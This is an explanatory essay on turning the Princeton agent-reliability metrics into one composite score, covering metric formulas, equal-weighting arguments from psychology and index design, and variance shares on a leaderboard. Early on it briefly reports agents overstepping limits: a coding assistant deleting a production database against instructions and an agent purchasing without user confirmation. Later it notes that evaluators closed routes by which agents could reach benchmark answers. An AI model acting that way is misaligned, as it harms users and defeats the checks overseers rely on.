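# Combining reliability metrics into one score: weights, deployment context and correlated metrics

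## What the reliability metrics measure and how they become one score

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web, running code or issuing a refund. An agent's reliability is how dependably it behaves, as distinct from how often it succeeds. Evaluators now measure reliability with sets of metrics, each a number from 0 to 1 for one aspect of the agent's behaviour, where higher is better. A composite score combines several of these metrics into one number, usually by a weighted average. A metric's nominal weight is the multiplier the designer gives it. The choice of weights matters because two people with the same measurements can rank the same agents differently if they choose different weights.

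*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve reliability metrics in four groups, and an overall score that uses eight of them. Princeton University's public leaderboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists all twelve metrics for fifteen agents, so anyone can recompute the overall score from its component metrics.

### Why one success rate is not enough, and why people still want one number

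Benchmarks for agents mostly report accuracy, the share of tasks that the agent completes successfully. An agent with 60% accuracy may succeed every time on the same 60% of tasks and fail every time on the rest, or it may have a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task. In the first case, a company can find out which tasks fail and send those to a person. In the second, it can't tell in advance which tasks to send, because the same task may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

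Accuracy also counts all failures equally. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents, both with 80% accuracy. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. They also cite real failures like the second agent's. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

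A list of separate metrics is therefore more informative than one score, but it is awkward to use. Developers want a clear target to optimise, which accuracy has always given them. A buyer who finds one agent more consistent and another better at flagging its own mistakes still has to pick one. Regulators want a criterion that outsiders can check. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), members of the same group urged NIST, the US standards institute, to develop common test protocols so that agents can be compared across systems and over time. They asked for thresholds on the four dimensions, not a single pass mark. But in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced plans for a reliability "index", hoping that a tracked figure would draw effort to the problem.

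### The twelve metrics

The four groups of metrics, called dimensions, are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They come from a survey of aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other fields where failures can kill people. A dimension score combines the scores of the metrics in one group.

**Consistency** is whether the agent does the same thing when it faces the same task again. Its main metric is outcome consistency. The evaluator runs each task $t$ a number of times, $K$, and records the share of successes $\hat p_t$. The task then gets a score of its own,

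$$s_t = (2\hat p_t - 1)^2 ,$$

and outcome consistency, $C_{\text{out}}$, is the plain average of these scores over all the tasks.

The square comes from the variance of a pass/fail result, which is $p(1-p)$ for a success rate $p$ and is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1 - p(1-p)/0.25$, which simplifies to $(2p-1)^2$. With five runs, a task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a four-to-one split scores 0.36. A three-to-two split, such as an airline agent approving the same refund request three times and refusing it twice, scores 0.04. The preprint of the paper had an error in this formula that gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, which the published version corrects.

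An agent that fails every attempt gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. This is deliberate, because the metrics are meant to be independent of accuracy, but the formula only partly achieves that. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in six cannot score below about 0.44, however erratic it is, while an agent that succeeds half the time can score as low as 0. The agent in last place on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 16.7% but the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the fifteen agents.

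The other three consistency metrics concern how the agent gets to its result:

- Trajectory consistency by distribution compares how often the agent uses each type of action in different runs of a task. It is one minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions.
- Trajectory consistency by sequence compares the order of the actions. It is one minus the average edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer.
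- Resource consistency is about cost, time and number of calls. For each resource the evaluator divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, averages these ratios, and takes $\exp(-\text{average})$. Typical swings of 20% around the mean give a score of about 0.82.

**Robustness** is whether performance holds up when conditions change. All three of its metrics have the same form, a ratio of accuracies with a cap at 1:

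$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right),$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is accuracy under normal conditions. For fault robustness the change is a broken tool, such as a timeout or a server error. For environment robustness (the leaderboard has it as "structural") it is a harmless change of format, say a renamed field or a date written another way. For prompt robustness it is a paraphrase of the instruction. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, and so does an agent that drops from 20% to 18%. An agent that happens to do better under the changed conditions gets no credit for it.

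**Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence is any guide to its success. After each task the evaluator asks the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, and compares the answer with the outcome. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success: of the tasks on which the agent claims 80% confidence, about 80% should succeed. The metric sorts tasks into bins by confidence, averages the gap between confidence and success across the bins, and subtracts the result from 1. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the tasks that succeed from those that fail. Its metric is the chance that a randomly chosen success carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, and the framework reports one minus this value:

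$$P_{\text{brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2 ,$$

with $c_i$ the confidence on task $i$ as a fraction and $y_i$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The three metrics can rank the same agents differently. Adapting an example from Rabanser and colleagues, take two agents that each succeed on 70% of their tasks. Agent A states 70% confidence every time. Agent B states 95% on the tasks it gets right and 30% on those it gets wrong. A's calibration score is a perfect 1.00, while B's is 0.875. But B's confidence levels distinguish every failure from the successes, which A's can't do because they are all the same. The Brier-based score is 0.79 for A and 0.97 for B, which is surely the right order for anyone who has to decide which answers to check.

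A score of 0.75 is poor here, because an agent would get it by answering "50%" to every confidence question. Nine of the fifteen agents on the leaderboard score lower.

**Safety** here has a narrow meaning, which is how much harm the agent does when it breaks a rule. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation of a set list of constraints, such as verifying a customer's identity before opening an account. Harm severity covers only the tasks with a violation. A language model rates the worst violation in each task as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0), and the harm severity score is one minus the average rating.

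### From twelve metrics to one number

The combination happens in two steps, first within each dimension and then across dimensions:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Con}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(C_{\text{out}} + C_{\text{traj}} + C_{\text{res}}\right), \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(C^{d}_{\text{traj}} + C^{s}_{\text{traj}}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Pred}} = P_{\text{brier}}$$

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Rob}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(R_{\text{fault}} + R_{\text{env}} + R_{\text{prompt}}\right)$$

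$$\mathcal{R} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\mathcal{R}_{\text{Con}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{Pred}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{Rob}}\right)$$

Princeton University's *Methodology* page explains two of these choices. The two trajectory metrics are averaged together first because a plain mean of all four consistency metrics would give trajectory half the weight in that dimension, since outcome and resources have only one metric each. The Brier score is the only metric used for predictability because it already contains both calibration and discrimination, so adding them would count them twice. Calibration and discrimination stay on the leaderboard as diagnostics.

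Safety also has a dimension score, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$, which is one minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. The paper reports this score separately from $\mathcal{R}$ because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

The agent at the top of the leaderboard scores 0.82 for consistency, 0.84 for predictability and 0.94 for robustness. The sum is 2.60, a third of that is 0.867, and the leaderboard gives 0.87. Multiplying the equations out gives the nominal weight of every metric in the overall score, and with it the makeup of that 0.87:

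| Metric | Top agent's score | Nominal weight in $\mathcal{R}$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.83 | 1/9 | 0.092 |
| Trajectory, distribution | 0.87 | 1/18 | 0.048 |
| Trajectory, sequence | 0.78 | 1/18 | 0.043 |
| Resource consistency | 0.81 | 1/9 | 0.090 |
| Brier-based score | 0.84 | 1/3 | 0.280 |
| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 1/9 | 0.111 |
| Environment robustness | 0.98 | 1/9 | 0.109 |
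| Prompt robustness | 0.84 | 1/9 | 0.093 |
| Calibration | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm severity | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are therefore equal across the three dimensions but not across the individual metrics. The Brier-based score has six times the weight of either trajectory metric, and four metrics have no weight.

### What the Princeton group tested

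The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026 and include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, GAIA, consists of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The study used 165 of them. In the airline tasks of the second, τ-bench, the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26. Dropping the flawed tasks raised predictability in particular, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

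Every agent ran every task five times. The group set the temperature, which controls random sampling in the model's output, to zero wherever the model allowed it, so the remaining variation comes from things like server load and rounding in parallel arithmetic. Then came the disturbances:

- five paraphrases of each instruction, written by GPT-4o to look like real typing, with abbreviations, fragments and typos;
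- faults in 20% of tool calls, mostly timeouts, server errors and rate limits;
- format changes of medium intensity in the data and the tools.

GPT-4o also judged safety. For the published version, the group removed three ways agents could access GAIA's answers, including a file with the correct label in a directory the agent could open.

The design is careful but has some weaknesses. The τ-bench evaluation uses only 26 tasks, so each one is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. Each benchmark was also run with only one scaffold (the code around the model that gives it tools and runs its loop). A different scaffold could give the same model a different reliability profile, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

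### Reliability rose less than accuracy

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily and overall reliability improved a little. The reliability improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Accuracy on the leaderboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third in reliability, and two agents with accuracies of 27.6% and 46.7% both score 0.76.

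Some dimensions have improved more than others. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but has stagnated or declined on GAIA, so models on GAIA have become better at estimating their overall success rate without becoming better at predicting which tasks they will fail. Outcome consistency remains low. Agents choose much the same types of action from run to run but vary the order. Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Most agents score near the maximum on fault and environment robustness, but surprisingly, many still struggle when a request is reworded.

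The gap between the accuracy trend and the overall reliability trend is hard to interpret, partly because the two are measured on different scales. A third of the overall score is also robustness, on which every agent scores between 0.84 and 0.99. Robustness therefore has little room to rise alongside accuracy, so some of the flatness comes from how the score is built. Rabanser and colleagues raised a related doubt about their preprint results. Reliability that improves more slowly than accuracy may still be improving fast, and a straight line through their data would have put agents at 100% reliability within three years. They do not expect progress to follow that line, because they think the step from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. The individual metrics are stronger evidence that reliability lags accuracy, since a flat line for outcome consistency or for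 discrimination on GAIA does not depend on how the metrics are averaged.

### Equal weights as a default, and an objection

The framework weights each dimension in the average at one third "by default", but the paper does not claim that these weights are correct and notes that "different deployment contexts may warrant alternative weightings". It lists the choice of metrics and the way of combining them among the subjective parts of the work. An appendix adds that a higher score on a metric is not always better. A code-generation agent in an automated build pipeline should give the same output for the same input, but a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time. Users of the framework may reweight a dimension, drop it, or treat it as a diagnostic.

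The paper lets practitioners choose the weights, but a reviewer on PREreview, a platform for open peer review, argues that it offers no principled guidance for choosing them. This was the first criticism in the public review of the preprint, although the reviewer strongly recommended acceptance. The right weights, the reviewer argues, depend on the application. In financial services, harm severity and compliance failures matter far more than uneven use of resources, while for a research assistant the reverse could be true.

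The financial example is a bigger problem for the framework than the reviewer seems to have noticed. Compliance and harm severity have a weight of zero in $\mathcal{R}$, so a bank cannot prioritize them by reweighting the three dimensions in the mean. It would have to add safety to the score or set a minimum safety score that the agent must meet whatever its other scores are.

As a remedy, the review suggests a matrix that maps three features of the deployment to recommended weights: reversibility, oversight and stakes. Reversibility is whether, and how easily, the effect of a wrong action can be undone. Oversight is review or intervention by a person or system able to catch a failure before it does harm. The stakes are how much harm a failure in that domain can do. The Princeton group has discussed much of this qualitatively. Rabanser and colleagues hold that an agent which succeeds on 90%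 of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its output, but still be unacceptable on its own. In its letter to NIST, the Princeton team called rollback and undo mechanisms especially critical where no human intervenes. It also asked NIST for guidance that matches reliability dimensions to contexts such as healthcare and finance. The review and the Princeton group thus agree that there is still no method for turning a description of the deployment into numerical weights.

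The reviewer also asked for a correlation analysis. If highly consistent agents also tend to be well calibrated, the overall score may double count, giving one underlying property more weight than intended because several metrics measure it. The framework guards against this within dimensions, through the separate average for trajectories and the use of the Brier score alone. It has no such guard between dimensions, and the published paper lists how they interact as an open research question. The leaderboard already has scores for fifteen agents on every metric, which is enough data for a first answer.

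## What equal weighting assumes, and when it is defensible

Equal weighting still requires a choice between weighting each metric equally and weighting each dimension equally, and this choice affects how much each dimension contributes to the score. The Princeton framework has ten metrics outside safety, with four for consistency and three each for predictability and robustness. Averaging all ten metrics gives consistency 40% of the weight and the other two dimensions 30% each, while averaging the three dimension scores gives each dimension a third.

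### How the grouping sets the weights

The framework averages its dimensions equally, but its designers could instead have given equal weight to each metric or each conceptual aspect. The overall score uses eight of the ten metrics, and only one of those eight measures predictability, so a flat mean of the metrics would give predictability an eighth of the weight. Princeton University merged the two trajectory metrics so that each conceptual aspect would get equal weight, and that reasoning applies just as well outside consistency. The overall score covers seven such aspects (outcome, trajectory, resources, confidence, faults, environment and prompts), so weighting them equally would give predictability about 14%.

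| Items that get equal weight | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dimensions | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Ten metrics outside safety | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Eight metrics in the overall score | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Seven aspects, trajectory merged | 42.9% | 14.3% | 42.9% |

These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent X scores 0.85 on every consistency metric, 0.75 on every predictability metric and 0.90 on every robustness metric, while agent Y scores 0.75, 0.86 and 0.90 respectively. Equal weights on the three dimensions put Y ahead, 0.837 to 0.833. Equal weights on ten metrics put X ahead, 0.835 to 0.828, and equal weights on eight metrics widen X's lead, 0.856 to 0.820.

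If there are $n$ metrics in $G$ groups and group $g$ has $n_g$ of them, a flat mean gives the group a share of $n_g/n$. A mean of group means gives it $1/G$, and each metric inside it gets $1/(G\,n_g)$. A group's weight in the flat mean therefore depends on how many metrics it contains. The Princeton code also computes two metrics that it leaves out of the score, one for how stable the agent's stated confidence is between runs and one for how well confidence sorts tasks for selective use. Adding both to the flat mean of ten metrics would cut robustness's share from 30% to 25%, without any judgment that robustness matters less. The grouped mean doesn't have this problem, but its weights depend on how the designer divides the metrics into groups. Splitting one dimension into two would take weight from the others.

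The same difficulty arises in probability theory with the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a ball gives red a probability of one half if the options are "red" and "not red", and one third if they are "red", "blue" and "green". The rule therefore settles the probabilities only if there is a reason for using one list of options rather than another. The Princeton group justifies its headings with the survey of safety-critical industries. The survey supports treating consistency, predictability and robustness as separate, but it doesn't show that each deserves a third of the weight.

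### The statistical case for equal weights

The best defence of equal weights comes from psychology, where researchers have long compared ways of predicting an outcome from several scores. A proper linear model uses the weights that best predict the outcome in the available data, usually found by regression. An improper linear model gets its weights some other way, such as by intuition, by chance or by making them all equal. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, presented five comparisons that he and Corrigan had summarised in 1974. The figures are correlations between the prediction and the actual outcome:

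| What they predicted | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new data | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

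In the first comparison, 29 clinical psychologists diagnosed 861 patients from 11 scores on a personality test. In the next two, graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten measures. The fourth used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how faculty rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. In the fifth, an artificial task, the experimenters assigned values to ellipses by a formula that the subjects had to learn.

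Equal weights beat the average judge in every comparison. Even random weights, averaged over 10,000 draws with only the sign of each weight fixed in advance, did at least as well as the average judge. More surprisingly, equal weights also beat regression on new data in three of the four comparisons that report a figure for it. Two of those wins are grade comparisons that use the same 90 students, so counting them as one leaves two wins and one loss. The loss came on the largest dataset, which had 78 patients for every predictor.

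Regression does badly on small samples because its weights fit the noise as well as the pattern, and a few outliers can change them a lot. Equal weights avoid both problems because they aren't estimated from the data. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor before it does better than equal weights on new cases, and the grade data had nine per predictor.

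The other half of the explanation is that being somewhat wrong about the weights costs surprisingly little. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, starts with a single predictor. Rescale the predictor and the outcome to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the correct coefficient be $\beta$. Anyone who uses $a$ instead loses a share $(\beta - a)^2$ of the outcome's variance. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the predictor explains 81% of the variance, and using 0.8 loses just one percentage point. For $k$ uncorrelated predictors the losses add up:

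$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\beta_i - a_i)^2 .$$

Wainer then supposes that each true coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and sets every weight to 0.5. The expected loss per predictor is the variance of a uniform distribution of width 0.5, which is $0.5^2/12 = 1/48$, so the total for $k$ predictors is $k/48$. Wainer gives half of this, $k/96$, because the integral in the paper omits the density of the distribution. With three predictors, the correct loss is about 6 percentage points of variance, out of roughly 81 that the true coefficients would explain, which is still modest.

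Weights near the best ones predict almost as well as the best ones, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". Einhorn and Hogarth (1975), whose work Wainer summarises, found that equal weights often beat regression on new data and almost never did drastically worse. They still preferred fitted weights once a sample was large enough to show that the true weights differ. Wainer would keep equal weights even then, because the loss is small even when the true weights are known.

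### Whether the argument carries over to reliability

Even if somebody did have an outcome to predict, such as the yearly cost of each agent's failures in deployment, the leaderboard has only fifteen agents for the eight metrics in the overall score, or fewer than two agents per metric. By Dawes's rule, a regression would need 120 to 160 agents to beat equal weights. So the statistical argument does support equal weights over weights fitted to the current leaderboard.

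But no such outcome exists yet for reliability scores. In the psychologists' studies, nobody knew the best weights exactly, but the correlation with grades or diagnoses showed how close equal weights came to them. Without an outcome, a reliability score has no best weights in that sense. Its weights express how much of one good quality the user would give up for another. As Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) point out in *Ratings and rankings*, the ratio of two weights in a weighted average is the rate at which one variable substitutes for the other. In the Princeton score, a fall of 0.03 in the Brier-based score cancels out a rise of 0.09 in outcome consistency, or a rise of 0.18 in the metric for the order of actions. The flat maximum can't show whether that is a fair exchange, which depends on how much each kind of failure harms the user.

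Both Dawes and Wainer thought that equal weights also work where nobody can measure the outcome. Dawes's main example is a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and identified three dimensions: stopping an attacker from shooting back, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones and found a bullet that the city council accepted.

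The Denver case is a good example of settling a dispute, but it is weaker evidence for equal weights than Dawes suggests. The chosen bullet was better than the existing one on all three dimensions, so it would have scored higher under any positive weights. Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and that any weighting rule would have picked one of those eight. The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were also almost identical, so weighting the three dimensions equally gave roughly two thirds of the weight to what was nearly one property. Treating the two as a single dimension would have given that property half the weight. Likewise, the weights don't matter when one agent beats another on every metric. The Denver case doesn't help in choosing between two agents when each is better at something.

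Dawes also defended his method against critics who complained that a correlation does not account for the consequences of mistakes. He replied that most social choices are comparative. For example, a university has a fixed number of places and wants the best applicants, so it only needs a good ranking. This reasoning applies to a buyer who has decided to deploy an agent and wants the best one, but not to a hospital deciding whether any available agent is dependable enough to work unsupervised, because the top-ranked agent may still not be good enough.

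The studies' results also depend on conditions that a reliability score may not meet. Dawes insists on rescaling the variables to the same mean and spread before combining them, and calls equal weighting without this step "nonsensical" for variables that aren't comparable. The reliability metrics all run from 0 to 1 but have different spreads, so equal weights do not give them equal influence on the ranking.

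The predictors should also correlate positively with one another. Take two variables, $X$ and $Y$, with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, and compare two scores with opposite priorities, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$. The correlation between the scores is

$$\frac{4 + 5\rho}{5 + 4\rho}.$$

If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, this is 0.80, the figure Dawes gives. It rises to 0.93 when $\rho$ is 0.5 and falls to 0.50 when $\rho$ is −0.5. So the choice of weights matters most when agents that do well on one metric tend to do badly on another. This may be true of some reliability metrics, since Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and robustness generally improve with model size, while consistency often declines.

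### When a higher score is worse

The most basic condition in the literature is knowing whether a higher value of each metric is better or worse. Dawes's random weights worked because he and Corrigan fixed the signs beforehand. Wainer advises leaving out any predictor whose direction is unknown.

Trajectory consistency is the clearest problem case. Suppose a coding agent has to add input validation to a login form. On one run it edits the web page first, on another it starts with the server, and on a third it begins by writing the tests. This variation is a nuisance for a company that has to review and sometimes roll back the agent's changes, even if the code always works, and it is a bigger problem for an auditor. But Rabanser and colleagues also point out that an agent that explores several routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles, or find a more efficient route, than one that follows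 a fixed plan. Users of a brainstorming tool may even raise the sampling temperature to get more variety.

A fixed positive weight produces the wrong ranking in such cases. If two brainstorming agents differ only in trajectory consistency, with one at 0.6 and the other at 0.9, the overall score is 0.033 higher for the more repetitive agent. That is almost a fifth of the gap between first and last place on the leaderboard.

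The framework allows users to drop the metric, which avoids this problem but shifts its weight to the other consistency metrics. If consistency becomes the mean of the two remaining parts, outcome and resource consistency each rise from a ninth of the overall score to a sixth. Someone who only wanted to stop rewarding fixed routes has therefore also given predictable resource use 50% more weight.

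Even with outcome consistency, the agent with the higher score can be the less useful one. Suppose two coding agents both succeed on half of their attempts. The first always solves the same half of the tasks, so its outcome consistency is a perfect 1. The second has an even chance on every attempt at every task, and with five runs per task it would score about 0.2. If an automatic test catches every failure and failed attempts do no damage, the second agent solves about 97% of the tasks with up to five attempts at each, while the first still solves 50%. Without the test, or if each failure sends a wrong refund to a customer, the first agent is easier to manage because it always fails on the same tasks.

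Under Wainer's rule, trajectory consistency should not be in a general-purpose score, because whether it counts for or against an agent depends on the use. The case for keeping outcome consistency is stronger, because it is still uncommon for outputs to be easy to check completely. But anyone who includes either metric is assuming something about how people will use the agent, and should state that assumption.

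### Equal weights as a convention

People who build country rankings have debated equal weights for decades, and they defend them more modestly than the psychologists do. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard guide, published by the OECD with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that most composite indicators use equal weights, which implies that all the variables are "worth" the same. It warns that equal weights can disguise the lack of a statistical or empirical basis, for instance when nobody understands the causal relationships well enough or when experts can't agree on an alternative. It adds that equal weighting is still a form of weighting, and that all weights, however they are chosen, are "essentially value judgements".

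According to the OECD handbook, composite scores are still valid as long as the whole process is transparent, with clear objectives and a test of whether the chosen model meets them. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* similarly advises designers to choose weights that fit the goals of the index and to consider whether they can explain the scheme to their audience.

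Equal weights are easy to communicate and tend to provoke less disagreement. *An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators* (2012) compared weighting schemes for the Index of Economic Well-being, a measure of living standards. Among the explicit sets of weights, the index's original unequal ones performed best, but they were controversial, and a move to equal weights reduced the controversy. The study concluded that equal weights were the "least objectionable" option. This conclusion concerns what people will accept and leaves open which parts of well-being matter most.

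A public leaderboard has a decent reason to use equal weights, because its visitors want agents for many different purposes and no single set of unequal weights would suit them all. A simple rule also makes it harder for a designer to tune the weights in favour of a particular vendor. But a designer who has seen the results can still choose among four ways of grouping the metrics, all of which count as equal weighting. It would be better to fix the grouping before seeing the results and publish the reasons for it.

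Paruolo and colleagues observe that users of an index treat its weights, including equal ones, as a judgement of relative importance. The one-third weights in the Princeton score, however, are a convention for comparing agents when nobody has specified how they will be used. They are not evidence that consistency, predictability and robustness matter equally. A company that knows what its agent will do, who will check the work and how serious a mistake would be has little reason to keep equal weights, because it has better information than the convention uses.

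## How spread and correlation change a metric's influence

The three dimensions of the Princeton score have equal weight, but predictability accounts for about 71% of the differences between overall scores on the leaderboard, consistency for about 16% and robustness for about 14%. This is because agents differ far more in predictability than in the other two dimensions. A metric's influence on a ranking depends on its weight, how widely it varies between agents and how it correlates with the other metrics.

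### The variance share

Take a composite score $C = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is an agent's score on metric $i$ and $w_i$ is the metric's nominal weight. The variance of $C$ between agents splits into one term per metric:

$$\operatorname{var}(C) = \operatorname{cov}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i,\; C\Big) = \sum_i w_i \operatorname{cov}(x_i, C).$$

Dividing each term by the total gives the metric's variance share,

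$$v_i = \frac{w_i \operatorname{cov}(x_i, C)}{\operatorname{var}(C)} = \frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} w_i w_j\, \rho_{ij}\, \sigma_i \sigma_j}{\operatorname{var}(C)},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of metric $i$ and $\rho_{ij}$ its correlation with metric $j$. The shares always add up to 1. In research on psychological testing this quantity has been known since the late 1960s as the "effective weight".

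Suppose a score averages two uncorrelated metrics with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.05. Their variances are 0.0225 and 0.0025, so the first metric accounts for 90% of the score's variance even though it has half the weight. Its spread is three times as large as the second metric's, and its influence is nine times as large because the formula squares the spread.

If the same two metrics have a correlation of 0.5, the shares become 81% and 19%. The share of the metric with the smaller spread grows because that metric tends to rise and fall with the one that dominates the score. If the two metrics have equal spreads, each has a 50% share whatever the correlation.

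With three or more metrics, correlation can make the shares unequal even when the spreads are the same. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates staff by averaging their publications, teaching and administrative work, after rescaling all three to the same variance. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and neither correlates with publications. Publications then have a share of $1/4.4$, or 23%, and the other two have 39% each, so a researcher could reasonably object that the equal weights favour teachers.

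### What happens on the leaderboard

The leaderboard doesn't list variance shares, but anyone can calculate them from its two-decimal dimension scores for the fifteen agents. The correlations are 0.42 between consistency and predictability, 0.17 between consistency and robustness, and 0.29 between predictability and robustness. The table gives the resulting shares, and what they would be if the dimensions were uncorrelated or had equal spread.

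| Dimension | Nominal weight | Standard deviation | Variance share | Share with zero correlations | Share with equal spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 33.3% | 0.043 | 16% | 9% | 34% |
| Predictability | 33.3% | 0.130 | 71% | 81% | 36% |
| Robustness | 33.3% | 0.045 | 14% | 10% | 31% |

(Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Unequal spread causes nearly all of the imbalance. With equal spreads, the correlations alone would move the shares only a few points away from a third. With the unequal spreads here, the correlations reduce the imbalance, since predictability's share would be 81% without them.

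For example, predictability accounts for 83% of the gap in overall score between the top agent and the agent in fourteenth place. The top agent scores 0.84 for predictability, and the fourteenth-place agent scores 0.46. Their consistency scores are closer, at 0.82 and 0.73, and the fourteenth-place agent is slightly better on robustness, with 0.95 against 0.94.

Part of the difference in spread comes from averaging. The consistency score is the mean of three parts whose standard deviations are 0.085 (outcome), 0.050 (trajectory) and 0.048 (resources). These parts aren't closely correlated, so an agent's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel, and the dimension score varies less than any of the three. The same happens with robustness. Predictability consists of the Brier-based score alone, so nothing cancels, but averaging all three predictability metrics wouldn't have changed the spread much.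 The standard deviation would still be about 0.115, because agents with good calibration tend to have good Brier scores too.

### Ceilings and the difficulty of the tests

Robustness has little influence partly because the tests are too easy for many agents. Eight of the fifteen agents score 1.00 for fault robustness and three score 1.00 for environment robustness. An agent that could cope with much worse faults gets the same score as one that only just copes with these, so the metric can't separate them. No agent reaches 1.00 for prompt robustness, where scores run from 0.76 to 0.96.

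Most of the small spread in robustness comes from three agents that score 0.84 or 0.85. The other twelve score between 0.92 and 0.99, with a standard deviation of only 0.021.

Rabanser and colleagues say that their disturbances cover a limited part of what agents meet in deployment and leave out database restructuring, new API versions and shifting document layouts. They also found that rewording an instruction did little damage to most leading models on τ-bench but caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. On τ-bench, only a few sequences of tool calls are valid, which limits how much a misreading can change what the agent does. On GAIA, a misreading may lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

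The choice of tests therefore also affects how much each metric influences the ranking. If the evaluators broke half of all tool calls instead of a fifth, the agents' fault scores would probably spread out, and robustness would influence the ranking more even though its nominal weight stayed at a third.

### How far to trust these figures

Fifteen agents are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.42 between consistency and predictability runs from about −0.12 to 0.77, so the data are compatible with no relationship or a strong one. The interval also assumes the fifteen observations are independent. The models come from only three companies, and successive models from one company probably resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger.

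The shares also depend on which agents are on the list. The two lowest-ranked agents have predictability scores of 0.46 and 0.43, and every other agent scores at least 0.59. Without those two, predictability's share falls from 71% to 55%, while the shares of consistency and robustness rise to 20% and 24%.

The change is larger for a buyer who considers only the six highest-ranked agents. Their predictability scores all lie between 0.79 and 0.84, while their consistency scores range from 0.72 to 0.84. Among these six, consistency has a share of 88%, predictability 19% and robustness −7%. The negative share means that robustness works against the overall ranking, because the more robust of these agents tend to be less consistent. Selecting agents by total score makes such patterns more likely, since an agent that is weak in one dimension must be strong in another to make the list. Rounding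 also matters with only six agents, whose robustness scores differ by at most 0.03. Still, the score clearly ranks the whole field mostly by predictability and the leading agents mostly by consistency, even though the weights are the same.

### Scaling is a weighting decision

Multiplying a metric by a number has the same effect on a ranking as multiplying its weight by that number. Choosing how to scale a metric from 0 to 1 is therefore partly a choice about weights, even if the designer thinks of it as a technical detail.

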